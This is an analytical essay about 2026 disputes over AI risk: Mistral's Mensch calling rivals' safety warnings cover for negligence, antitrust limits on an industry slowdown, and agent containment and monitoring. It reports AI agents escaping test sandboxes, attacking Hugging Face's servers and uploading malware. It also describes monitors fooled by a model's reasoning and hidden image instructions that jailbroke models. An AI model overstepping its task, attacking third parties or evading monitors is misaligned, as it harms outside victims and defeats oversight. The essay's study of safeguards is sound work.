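If the plaintiffs prove an agreement to slow down, safety may be a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered an engineers' rule against competitive bidding. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Court ruled that competitors cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Amodei's concern about a commercial "race to the bottom" resembles the engineers' argument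 closely enough to give him an honest reason to ask for a waiver.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) nonetheless called the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Their suspicion is reasonable if the exemption would cover discussions of prices, release dates or customers. A waiver limited to safety tests, with a government official in the room and published minutes, would be much less useful to a cartel. The wording of a waiver would therefore be better evidence of the companies' aims than Amodei's request for one.

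The subscribers would also have to show what they lost. Someone who pays $20 a month might argue that a slowdown left the service worth 5% less than it would otherwise have been, a loss of $1 a month before damages are tripled. To accept that figure, a court would need to estimate how good the models would have been without the agreement and whether the missing improvements would have been safe to sell.

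The suit gives Mensch only limited support. According to Stan, the plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own or ask the government for rules. Like Kersting, they object to the companies deciding the matter among themselves.

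### Critics who want more restraint

Some of the companies' harshest critics believe the warnings and think the companies are not acting on them. Coxon, who worked on safety at OpenAI and Anthropic before leaving in September, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. Trent (2026) reports in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Hubinger put the chance of disaster within ten years above 10%. Trent saw the sequence, from the resignation to the essay, as marketing for a company that has always promoted itself as safety-focused.

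Kahn explained the unusual attention to Coxon differently. Better-known people had given similar warnings with less effect, but by September the public had read about the Hugging Face break-in and many people had used agents themselves. The approaching share sales probably helped too. If Kahn is right, the incidents made the warnings more believable, and the warnings gave people a reason to keep reading about the incidents.

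David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI answered that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. Robinson's criticism is important because he was well placed to compare the reports with what the company did. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, went further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), urging safety-minded employees to leave as well. A company that loses its most cautious staff may become less careful. But if they have little influence there, they may do more good outside, where they can speak freely.

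The largest protest came on 18 November, shortly before Anthropic's planned share sale. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first". It also accuses the company of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public, quietly weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for rules that serve its own interests. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced that the center, a research and advocacy group, had joined the signatories. Frank's *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (2026) reported that about 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November.

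The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart and the physicist Sheldon Glashow, both Nobel laureates, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and the legal scholars Laurence Tribe and Lawrence Lessig. Their aims differ. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants the world to stop developing superintelligence. Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos, helped found effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to develop faster. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) points out that both signed the same three-sentence statement, in part by highlighting Verdon's signature.

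The group was so broad that it could agree on very little. The signatories call only for people to "reject" what they describe as Anthropic's reckless attempt to amass power. They don't ask for a pause, a licence or a delay to the share sale. Their statement supports a charge of hypocrisy, but it adds no evidence of negligence because it doesn't mention any of the break-ins. In *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*, Combs (2026) reported the related complaint that Anthropic had retreated from its promises on regulation.

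Some signatories have commercial interests of their own. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Musk's xAI, now runs another AI company. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because he sells AI has to discount their criticism somewhat too.

Amodei answers the charge of hypocrisy by arguing that a careful company at the front can raise the others' safety standards. He says that Anthropic has instructed new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and that rivals then took an interest in those practices. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field, and his own examples are not enough to show that the gains in safety outweigh this acceleration. Karpf noted that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

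### Three meanings of "cover"

The word "cover" can describe at least three different things, and critics often move between them.

Mensch's charge could mean that the heads of the AI companies do not believe their own warnings about the danger. Apart from private messages, the best evidence for this would be warnings that appeared only when they were profitable and stopped when they became expensive.

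The public record mostly suggests that Amodei's concern about AI risk is sincere. He dates his work on the subject to 2016, before Anthropic existed, and he testified to the US Senate about regulation in 2023. In June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in, he argued that the government should be able to block dangerous AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would call his proposal a marketing ploy or an attempt to lock in Anthropic's dominance. Karpf thinks every proposal in the September essay would benefit Anthropic, but he still believes that Amodei means what he says. He doesn't extend that trust to Altman or Musk.

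OpenAI's conduct is harder to interpret. Fortune reported on 26 September that the company was pausing training for a second time because agents had escaped a sandbox the weekend before. The pause that began on 20 September was therefore public three days before Mensch spoke, and he could have taken it into account, although the dates of OpenAI's own papers might suggest that it became public only in October. It is probably also the pause that OpenAI's spokesperson mentioned to the Associated Press on 27 September. The pause was expensive, but it is weaker evidence of sincerity than a secret one would have been, because a public pause also improves the company's standing with regulators.

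A company may believe its warnings about future systems and still use them to divert attention from what its agents have already done. Evidence for this would include instructions telling press officers to answer questions about a break-in by talking about future risk. Outsiders could also check whether reporters and officials asked fewer questions after such warnings.

Amodei's essay is a poor example of this, because he gives the Hugging Face break-in as one of his two main reasons and links to Anthropic's account of its own incidents. But the charge has some merit. When he explains why the break-in worries him, he describes how the agents behaved and what stronger ones might do, without discussing the monitoring that OpenAI had and failed to use, or the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests. A reader could conclude that the technology had failed and that nobody in particular had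 been careless.

Regulators pursued the incidents while the debate about future risk continued, so any company that hoped to escape questions did not. It is unclear whether they would have pressed harder without the debate, because there is no good comparison with similar incidents that happened without one.

A company may also use failures, including its own, to argue for rules that its competitors would find harder to meet. Evidence for this charge could come from the text of the proposed rules and the companies' lobbying records. The charge would be stronger if a company asked for limits on how fast firms far behind it could progress, or for requirements that it already met and others could not afford. It would be weaker if the company accepted limits on itself and supported exempting smaller firms.

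This meaning has the most support in the public record. Amodei cites the break-in as a reason for common limits, and Anthropic was ready to adopt embedded evaluators before its rivals were. But the evidence shows an advantage to Anthropic more clearly than an intention to hurt anybody. A company that believes in a safety practice will usually adopt it first and then recommend it to everyone, so from outside, sincere belief looks the same as an attempt to hurt rivals. The details of the speed limits would reveal more, because Anthropic is one of the leaders and would lose a good deal if the limits applied mainly to leaders.

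Mensch said the debate was a cover for negligence, which, taken literally, is a charge of diversion. Two weeks earlier, Mistral had complained about rules that burden rivals. The two charges are hard to reconcile, because a company that presents its failures as proof that the industry needs new rules draws attention to them. It could hide its own failures and publicize a competitor's, but Anthropic published its incidents in July, more than a month before Amodei used OpenAI's.

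### Motive and truth

None of these charges, even if proved, would show that AI is safe. A fire alarm salesman has a motive to exaggerate the risk of fire, but the risk is still real. A motive does change how much anyone can learn from the warning itself.

Suppose a neutral listener thinks there is a 20% chance that agents will soon be able to cause a catastrophe. If a company would warn of this whether or not the danger was real, because it profits either way, its warning is evidence of neither danger nor safety, and the listener should stay at 20%. Now suppose a researcher resigns to give the same warning, and would have a 30% chance of doing so if the danger were real and a 5% chance if it were not. The listener should move to 60%.

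The second figure may be too generous. People who already feared AI are more likely to become safety researchers, so they may resign in alarm even when the danger is small. If the probability of a false alarm is 20% instead of 5%, the listener's estimate should rise only to about 27%. Coxon's resignation is better evidence than a chief executive's essay, but it isn't conclusive.

The evidence for the incidents does not depend on anyone's sincerity. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own servers before it knew who was responsible, and METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' records. Someone who distrusts Amodei, Altman and Coxon would still have to explain why hundreds of agents attacked an outside company that nobody had told them to attack.

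The same rule applies to people who reject the warnings. A company that is behind has a motive to call a slowdown unnecessary, just as leading companies have a motive to call for one. Lescure and Abbou may want Europe to catch up and still be right that Amodei's plan is badly designed.

Another difficulty for Mensch is that his charge of negligence depends on some of the danger he accuses his rivals of talking up. In the earlier example of the Hand formula, isolating a test would cost a developer $2 million. If an escaped agent could do at most $10 million of damage, leaving out the isolation would be negligent only if the chance of an escape were above 20%. If the agent could do $1 billion of damage, the threshold would fall to 0.2%. Letting agents escape was therefore more careless the more harm they can do, and anyone who thinks they are nearly harmless should regard the summer's incidents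 as embarrassing but minor.

This supports the warnings only in part. Mensch's charge of negligence against OpenAI or Anthropic requires that agents can break into companies and do expensive damage, not that they could take over the internet within a year, let alone kill everyone. He can consistently hold that agents are dangerous enough to require good containment but not a slower industry.

But negligence at two of the best-funded developers would also support some of what Amodei proposes. If companies with that much money and expertise left out cheap precautions, others probably will too, which gives customers and neighbours good reason to want inspectors whom the companies cannot dismiss, rather than letting the companies regulate themselves.

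Whether it also strengthens the case for a slowdown depends on why the companies were careless. OpenAI already had monitors that could read its agents' reasoning in July, and Anthropic could have checked an internet connection at any time. Neither needed a pause in AI development to take these precautions. If their staff overlooked them, Mensch's remedy of better containment and monitoring fits the failure. If they skipped them because a release date was close and a rival was about to overtake them, the pace of competition was part of the cause, and the same pressure could lead them to skip better safeguards too. OpenAI's internal messages from the days before it restarted its hacking tests on 7 July might help show which explanation is right.

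## What Mensch and Mistral have said about AI risk since 2023

Since Mistral released its first model in September 2023, Mensch has regarded models as tools and expected the people who build products with them to make those products safe. His preference for better containment over a slower pace fits that view. His account of the danger has changed more; before September 2026, he mostly accused his rivals of exaggerating it.

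### A model as a programming language

At a conference in October 2023, Mensch described Mistral's models as "middleware", meaning software that developers use to build other software, and "almost as a programming language". He pointed out that people can use a programming language to write malware as well as useful programs. He concluded that responsibility for the safe distribution of AI "lies with the application maker", according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023).

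Mensch was answering criticism of Mistral's first model, Mistral 7B, which would explain in detail how to make a bomb, while ChatGPT and Meta's Llama refused. "It was not a mistake," he said. He thought the best way to make AI safe was to build a model that could answer anything and then instruct it what to refuse. Mistral 7B came with no moderation, though Mensch accepted that companies like his should give developers tools to add it.

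A sensible argument for this is that a chatbot for schoolchildren and an assistant for a quarry's explosives engineers need different limits, and the company that builds each one knows its users better than Mistral does. But the approach works only if somebody adds the limits. Anyone who downloaded Mistral 7B could question it directly, with no application maker to take responsibility. Mensch's comparison also leaves out the important fact that a programming language doesn't contain instructions for making a bomb.

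Leaving safety to application makers also makes rare faults hard to notice. Suppose an agent does something harmful in one task out of 100,000, and 10,000 businesses each give it 1,000 tasks a year. The average business would see one failure in a century and might reasonably conclude that its agent was safe. Together, the businesses would see about 100 failures a year, and the model's maker could spot the pattern if they reported them. The maker can also change the training that caused the fault, which customers usually can't do unless they have the weights and the skill to retrain the model.

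### The EU AI Act

When Mensch made these remarks, the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. The first draft regulated AI mainly by its use, with strict rules for purposes such as hiring and policing. After the success of ChatGPT, the European Parliament also wanted to impose duties on makers of general-purpose models. Mistral opposed this and argued that the law should focus on the safety of finished products. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the company, was one of the best-known critics of the stricter drafts.

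In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments took a similar position and proposed codes of conduct for model makers instead of binding rules. A month later the negotiators agreed on binding rules, but with lighter duties for open-weight models unless they pose a systemic risk, so Mistral got part of what it wanted.

In July 2025 Mistral joined Airbus, the chip-machine maker ASML and other large companies in signing an open letter that asked the Commission for a two-year delay to the law, as MLex reported in *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act*. The Commission refused, and the law's duties for general-purpose models began to apply that August.

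This history complicates Mistral's later complaint about rules designed to favour American incumbents. Mistral resisted the AI Act's rules on models even though European institutions wrote the Act and some of those incumbents also lobbied against parts of it. Its opposition to such rules therefore predates its worry about regulatory capture and extends beyond it. That worry may be justified, but Mistral would probably have objected to most versions of Amodei's plan, including one that gave Anthropic no advantage.

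### "Creating God"

In April 2024 Mensch told the New York Times that the heads of big technology companies had a "very religious" fascination with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can perform tasks as well as people or better. He said all the talk of AGI was about "creating God" and that, as a strong atheist, he believed in neither God nor AGI (Hogg, 2024, *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI*).

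This argument is weak because AGI is a matter of which tasks a machine can do, and atheism has no bearing on that. Mensch may only have meant that his rivals talked about AGI with more faith than evidence. He did not dismiss AI's power, and said in the same interview that workers would need to retrain in something like two years, instead of the ten they had in earlier industrial revolutions.

Mensch also said it wasn't safe to trust American competitors to set the ground rules for AI, and that Europe needed its own champion. He and Mistral made much the same complaint about market power in 2026. Hogg observed that Mensch wanted light regulation in Europe, which might partly explain why he dismissed the technology's more worrying potential. Mensch's critics were questioning his motives on similar grounds more than two years before he questioned Amodei's.

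### Fear as marketing

By May 2026 Mensch was criticizing the discussions around Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that some banks could not get. He called them "fear-mongering", according to The Star's *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* (2026). He said technology from Mistral and from other American and Chinese firms could already detect security flaws.

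Even if Mensch was right about the other models, this is a poor reason for calm. If only one company has a model that finds security flaws, that company can decide who uses it, but if many companies have one, attackers can get one more easily. Mensch's point works better as a complaint about advertising, since it suggests that Anthropic's model was less special than people thought. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public library during a test, so at least some of the alarm was reasonable.

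Mensch instead stressed the danger of dependence. A model has to read source code to search it for flaws, and he said that letting Mythos scan the French military's code would create an "irreparable dependency". He expressed the same priorities in *Words from the CEO*, his foreword to Mistral's paper on Europe, which lists surveillance, economic decline, strategic weakness and the erosion of democratic freedoms as the risks Europe runs if it does nothing about its technological gap.

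At the end of May he applied the 2023 responsibility rule to armies. "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business," he told the news agency AFP, whose report Space War carried. He was speaking about defence customers, who account for 10 to 15 percent of Mistral's revenue and include the French, Singaporean and Luxembourg armed forces. Pope Leo had criticised the military use of AI that week and urged international regulation to curb its development. According to RTÉ's *Mistral CEO rejects Pope Leo's AI criticism*, Mensch answered that Europe needed its own tools to deter rivals who used the technology. He added that "anguish" about AI was to be expected.

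Mensch's position is defensible, because an elected government has a better claim than a software company to decide how its army fights. But leaving that decision to the government can't be a supplier's only duty. Under the common-law rule of negligent entrustment, someone who gives a dangerous thing, such as a car, to a person they know is unfit to use it can share the blame for a resulting accident. A company that sold agents to a customer it knew was careless would be in a similar position.

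In June Mensch attacked the "marketing of fear" and accused his American competitors of wanting to "solidify monopolies", in the words of franceinfo's headline. In July he warned businesses about the leverage that closed models give their providers, Stan reported. Until then, he had publicly described the danger of AI mostly as a story his rivals told to sell products or obtain favourable rules.

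### The statement of 15 September

Two days after Amodei's essay, Mensch responded on X to the talk of catastrophe. He advised companies not to slow down in designing AI or creating their own models and systems, and promised that they would then face no apocalypse. He was using the idea of an apocalypse to give business advice, and did not assess in the post how dangerous AI is.

Mistral's statement to the press the next day was far more serious. AFP's *Empresa de IA Mistral critica atores* (2026), a report in Portuguese, gives most of it. Mistral conceded that models become "powerful actors" once they have some freedom to act and access to tools. It said that the risk was not only technical, and that negligent deployment of AI agents had already led to serious consequences in recent months.

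Mistral was already speaking of negligence two weeks before the CNBC interview. It also complained, in the English wording that Loeve and colleagues quote, that some incumbents were "pushing for regulation designed to favour them over competitors". These were separate complaints. On CNBC, Mensch presented the safety debate as a way of hiding the negligence, but the published parts of the statement do not.

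Mistral had some reason to be suspicious that Tuesday, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind announced the same day that they were working on a body to oversee AI risks.

The statement also listed three requirements for deploying a model safely: suitable computing infrastructure, proper supervision and a strict separation of access rights. Separating access rights means giving each agent only the permissions its task requires. An agent that checks invoices, for example, might be able to read the accounts but not make payments or create new passwords.

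Mistral's list of three measures fits the summer's incidents well. Anthropic's open internet connection was an infrastructure fault, and OpenAI's unused monitors were a supervision fault. OpenAI's agents could also read far more stored secrets than a hacking exercise required. The three measures could have prevented or limited the damage, though none would have made the models less likely to attempt attacks.

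According to Loeve and colleagues, Mistral also noted that the risks had already been clear for months. It was probably suggesting that nothing new had happened in September to justify the sudden appeals, so the incumbents must have had another reason. This is weak evidence of motive, since a run of break-ins would naturally prompt such appeals.

The remark is more relevant to the charge of negligence, which depends on what the developers could foresee, but it is awkward for Mensch whichever months Mistral had in mind. If the risks became clear in July, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the break-ins, the remark doesn't show that either company should have foreseen them. If the risks were already clear in May or June, the remark does support the charge, but Mensch was dismissing his competitors' warnings as fear-mongering and marketing in those months.

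Mensch could have been right both times. The warnings he dismissed may have been about one model's supposedly unique powers, or about distant catastrophes, while the risk Mistral called clear came from agents with too many tools and too little supervision. Still, his charge of negligence would have been stronger if he had warned about badly supervised agents in May.

### October 2026

On 8 October Mensch told the radio station France Inter that Mistral was "a few months" away from catching up with the American giants, a more definite claim than his earlier remark on CNBC that their lead was "not extremely large". Two days before the France Inter interview, Mistral had launched Mistral Large 4, which he called a technological leap. He said the model could run "for hours and hours" because Mistral had trained it with much more computing power. Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral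 va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026) adds that he played down the apocalyptic risks of AI.

A model that works for hours without help is more useful but also has more time to do something unexpected. The Claude models that got into real systems did so in exercises lasting 10 hours or more, and OpenAI had let some of its agents reason for unusually long periods. If Mistral is a few months behind, it will soon have to contain models about as capable as those that broke out in the summer, and do so in its own tests, before any customer can take responsibility.

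On 15 October Mensch published an essay on LinkedIn called *Build or surrender*. He wrote that it would be "a fundamental mistake" for Europe to leave frontier models to the United States and China and concentrate on using them well, as some European leaders had suggested. According to Constantin's summary, Mensch argued that Europe made the same choice with the internet and now pays American cloud and software companies more than €260 billion a year. He also argued that the owner of a closed model decides what it costs, what customers may use it for and which versions stay available.

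Five days later, he said on a talk show that Europe would get "leftovers" if it stopped building frontier models, and a "big trade balance problem" if its apps ran on American or Chinese models. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was among those who thought Europe had more to gain from using frontier AI than from building it.

The concern is reasonable, because a customer of a closed model does depend on its owner's decisions. But Mensch also wrote that Europe risked an economic dependence "unprecedented in the history of civilizations". That is a large claim, since Europe would still have its own industry, courts and armies. The claim is also frightening, and Mensch's company sells the remedy. If that were enough to make a warning "marketing of fear", the label would also apply to his own essay.

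### Whether the old and new positions fit together

Since 2023, Mensch has consistently said that American companies have too much power over AI and should not write its rules, and that whoever puts a model to use is responsible for the result. His description of models has changed a great deal. In 2023 he compared them to a programming language, but by September 2026 Mistral was calling models with tools "powerful actors".

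On the most charitable reading, Mensch has always distinguished between what a model can do and what people allow it to do, and he is now applying that distinction to agents. A model that only produces text can't break into anything by itself. It becomes dangerous when somebody connects it to tools, passwords and the internet, and such agents were far less capable in 2023 than they are now.

This reading also explains why Mensch could blame the developers. In the summer's tests, OpenAI and Anthropic were using their models as well as making them. They chose the tasks, supplied the tools and turned off the filters. Under the rule Mensch laid down in 2023, they were responsible for what the agents did, and would have been just as responsible if they had been testing somebody else's model. He can say this without believing in superintelligence, because an ordinary break-in is harmful enough.

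The principle fits less well with what Anthropic learned about its own models. A programming language has no tendencies of its own, and a program that goes wrong is still following instructions someone wrote. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 tended to continue an attack after seeing signs that its target was real. The people who set up the test should have closed the internet connection, but the tendency came from the model, and a bank that bought an agent with the same fault could not easily discover it. Once Mensch grants that agents "do things that you do not expect", he has to give their makers some of the responsibility he used to assign to application makers.

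Mensch has already moved a little in this direction, since Mistral supplies its customers with monitoring systems. This too matches his position in 2023, when he said that model makers should provide tools for adding limits. Supplying such tools is a lighter duty than showing, before a sale, that the model itself does not behave recklessly.

His case against worrying about larger dangers has also weakened. In 2024 he could dismiss them by saying that he did not believe in AGI. By October 2026 he was promising models that were bigger, much better at mathematics and able to work for hours on their own, and he had agreed that the existing ones already surprised people. This doesn't make a catastrophe likely. But if today's agents do unexpected things, he needs a reason other than disbelief in AGI to think that the surprises will stay small as the agents improve.

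## Mistral's safeguards and commercial interest

Mensch proposes containing and monitoring unpredictable agents, and Mistral sells businesses the tools to do so. His argument depends on how well such tools can work, and he has more standing to make it if Mistral takes the same care with its own models.

### How to contain and monitor an agent

In an invented example, a manufacturer wants an agent to reorder spare parts. Its engineers might set up the controls as follows.

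1. They give the agent its own account, which can read stock levels and draft orders but can't pay anyone or change a supplier's bank details.
2. They limit its network access to three suppliers' websites. A separate program blocks every other address, so the limit holds even if the agent ignores its instructions.
3. They log each command the agent issues, each result it receives and, where possible, the reasoning in between. The log is on a computer the agent can't write to, since otherwise it could erase the record.
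4. They add automatic checks. Fixed rules catch obvious problems, such as an order above a set size, and a second AI model looks for trouble that no rule describes, such as a sudden search for passwords.
5. They require a person to approve anything expensive or hard to undo before the agent does it.
6. They prepare a way to stop the agent, which ends its program, cancels its passwords and closes its connections. Ending the program may not be enough if the agent has started another copy elsewhere.

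The limits on permissions and network access work even when nobody is watching, but an agent can still misuse whatever access they leave open. OpenAI's agents got out in July through a service they needed for installing software, so engineers have to treat every permitted connection as a possible way out. Human approval can fail for a different reason, because someone who sees 300 routine orders a day may soon stop reading them.

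Mistral's main product for this work is Studio, which businesses use to build, test and run agents. The Next Web's *Mistral CEO warns closed AI models give providers 'immense leverage'* describes it as a control plane, a central place from which a business governs its AI systems. In the July post that the article covers, Mensch also argued that access control is especially difficult with AI because models are so good at finding information that employees were never meant to see. An assistant that can read a company's whole personnel archive might tell any employee what a colleague earns, so its permissions have to depend on who is asking.

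In its September funding announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, Mistral promises customers systems that are "fully controllable and auditable". Good logs can make an agent auditable, but no monitor can make it fully controllable.

### What a monitor catches and misses

Imagine a monitor that checks 1,000,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. It catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for any monitor. On average, the results are:

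- harmful actions caught: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- harmful actions missed: 10 × 0.05 = 0.5
- false alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real, even though the monitor correctly clears about 99.9% of the harmless actions. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, staff will spend about 84 hours finding nine or ten harmful actions. That is worth the time if one of them would have wiped a customer database. But people who have just dismissed 100 false alarms may also dismiss a real one, and they can misjudge an alarm they take seriously. OpenAI's staff correctly traced the June alert to a hacking test and still advised that the test could continue.

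The manufacturer could make the monitor less sensitive. If that cut the false alarm rate to 0.01%, staff would have only about 100 false alarms to check. But if it also cut the catch rate to 70%, the monitor would miss an average of three harmful actions instead of 0.5.

At half a missed harmful action per million, the misses add up when many companies use the same system. Mistral says it serves more than 125 large businesses. If 125 businesses each ran a million agent actions a month under this monitor, it would miss about 60 harmful actions a month in total.

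The catch rate may also fall with a new model. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can be misled by that reasoning, and one of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case this way. In the example, a fall in the catch rate from 95% to 80% would raise the number of missed actions from 0.5 to 2 per million. A business should therefore retest its monitor with each new model, and Mensch's remedy needs continuing research to keep working.

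### Mistral's own safety record

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Mistral and other developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a document setting out which severe risks it would test for and what it would do if a model proved too dangerous. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes Mistral among the companies that signed but had not published a framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Mistral still had none in June 2026, and the company does not appear to have published one since.

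Cost is a poor excuse for not writing a framework. In August 2025 METR (2025) updated an example framework that any company may copy freely, covering the whole process from identifying risks to deciding which are acceptable. The tests behind a framework cost much more, but a careful developer should be running them anyway.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, gave Mistral an F and ranked it last of nine companies. Mistral scored 0.33 out of 4.3, compared with 2.66 for Anthropic and 2.28 for OpenAI. The institute found no public mention of tests of Mistral Large 3, Mistral's flagship model at the time, for hacking ability, autonomous AI research or scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people in charge of it. It also found no mention of outside safety testing before release. Mistral did not answer the institute's survey.

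The index relies mostly on public information, so it is hard to tell from a low grade whether a company does little about safety or just discloses little. Companies also get credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which Mensch was unlikely to sign. A company's opinions about future AI are a poor guide to whether it has secured its test computers.

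The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, a few weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. Agents from the top two companies in its ranking, Anthropic and OpenAI, then made the news. Mensch could fairly reply that Anthropic left an internet connection open and OpenAI left its monitors off despite having detailed frameworks. That shows that published frameworks are not enough, but it gives no reason to think that Mistral's unpublished practices are better.

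Mistral has also signed the EU's code of practice for AI developers. Its safety chapter, set out by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, applies only to models that pose a systemic risk, which the EU AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ arithmetic operations of training. Mistral's new flagship, Mistral Large 4, probably exceeds that. The company trained it for roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips, as Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reported. If each chip managed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed, the total would be

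4,000 × 10¹⁵ × 5.2 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁵

This is only a rough estimate, but the chips would have had to run at less than half that rate to stay below the threshold.

According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, signatories must decide in advance which levels of risk they will accept, and document their compliance in a framework and a report on each model. Companies give these documents to the European Commission's AI Office and need not publish them in full. Mistral may therefore have shown regulators much that the public hasn't seen, in which case the F is too harsh. The Commission could clear this up by saying whether it has received Mistral's documents, without revealing their contents.

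### Tests before and after release

Mistral offered a preview of Large 4 on 6 October and planned about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities before it published the weights. It also had security companies test the model's ability to find and repair software flaws. Mistral reports that the model refused 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, the highest rate among the open models it compared.

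Those tests cover usefulness and the response to harmful requests, but in the summer's incidents the Claude models were following legitimate instructions when they attacked real companies. A high refusal rate doesn't protect against a model that oversteps while doing what its user asked. Somebody may have tested Large 4 for this behavior, but outsiders can't easily find out who, because Mistral described its early testers only as governments and enterprises (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

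Mistral also kept training the model during those three weeks. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents that work through a command line, rose from 28% to 41%. Anyone who tested only the October preview therefore tested a noticeably weaker model than the one Mistral published. The company may have given some testers later versions. It would be useful to know whether it did, because a developer cannot correct copies of an open model after release the way it can correct a hosted one.

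Outside tests of older Mistral models gave mixed results. MLCommons' *Mistralai Mistral Large 2402* rated a 2024 model "Very Good" overall in a test of ordinary chat. Enkrypt AI's *Multimodal Red Teaming Report* (2025) rated two image-reading Mistral models at very high risk of producing child sexual exploitation material and information about weapons of mass destruction. Newswav's *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone'* reported that the harmful answers came from instructions hidden inside image files. Enkrypt sells protection against such attacks, so it had a reason to advertise them. Neither result helps much in judging how Mistral contains agents in 2026.

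Nobody appears to have reported a Mistral agent escaping a test and breaking into someone else's computers. The lack of reports is weak evidence that Mistral contains its agents well, because Anthropic learned of its own cases only by searching its records. Mistral does not appear to have announced a similar search.

A smaller developer may also have a clean record by luck. Anthropic's July search found about one harmful run in 23,500. If another developer had the same faults but had carried out only 5,000 such runs, there would be about an 81% chance that none was harmful. The comparison would be fairer if Mistral published how many hacking tests it runs and how it isolates them.

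### Who watches Mistral Large 4

Mistral published the weights of Large 4 on Hugging Face on 29 October. Businesses can use Mistral's models in three ways, and a different party is responsible for monitoring in each.

| How a business gets a model | Who can monitor it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Through Mistral's online service | Mistral and the business | Either of them |
| As confidential weights under a contract | The business | The business |
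| As open weights | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy |

Mistral can enforce rules on its own service. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* recorded that the company's terms provide for automated moderation. Its usage policy, as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI · Mistral AI Usage Policy*, bans creating malware and exploiting vulnerabilities.

Mistral has less control when it supplies confidential weights under contract. Under its *Partner-served deployment terms*, a customer must guard the weights like its own secrets and tell Mistral immediately if anyone accesses them without permission. Mistral needs these clauses to protect a valuable product, and they also mean it still knows who holds the model.

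Mistral does not know who has a copy of an open-weight model or what they do with it. Large 4 is too big for an ordinary computer, but Stanciuc reported that a compressed version runs on four of Nvidia's data-centre chips. Cloud companies rent out these chips at prices a criminal group could afford. The cloud company might be the only outsider able to notice misuse, but it usually doesn't inspect the programs its customers run.

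Some customers already use Large 4 for automated penetration testing, in which agents attack the customer's own software to find weaknesses. This resembles the work the Claude models were doing when they left their exercises. A customer who enters one wrong address could send an agent to attack a stranger's server. Customers who run their own copy of the model have to supply the permissions, network limits, logs and someone to respond to alarms, and Mistral would learn of an accident only if someone reported it.

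NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, a technical page for the previous model, also calls for further testing, with data from the particular use, whenever someone builds the model into a larger system. This follows Mensch's old rule that the application maker is responsible. A bank has specialists who can do the testing, but a company with ten employees probably has to hire Mistral or skip it.

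### The case for open weights

Customers have a good practical reason to want weights they can keep. In June 2026 a US export-control order forced Anthropic to suspend two of its most capable models for nearly three weeks, and businesses that relied on them could do nothing about it. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Fortune that once the weights are public "it's impossible to cut off access." *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) also reports his claim that continuity is the top request from customers in regulated industries.

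Control over the model also helps in an emergency. Hugging Face's staff used an open model to investigate the July break-in after Anthropic's Opus and Fable refused much of the work. They ran it on their own computers, so they sent none of the stolen credentials in their logs outside the company.

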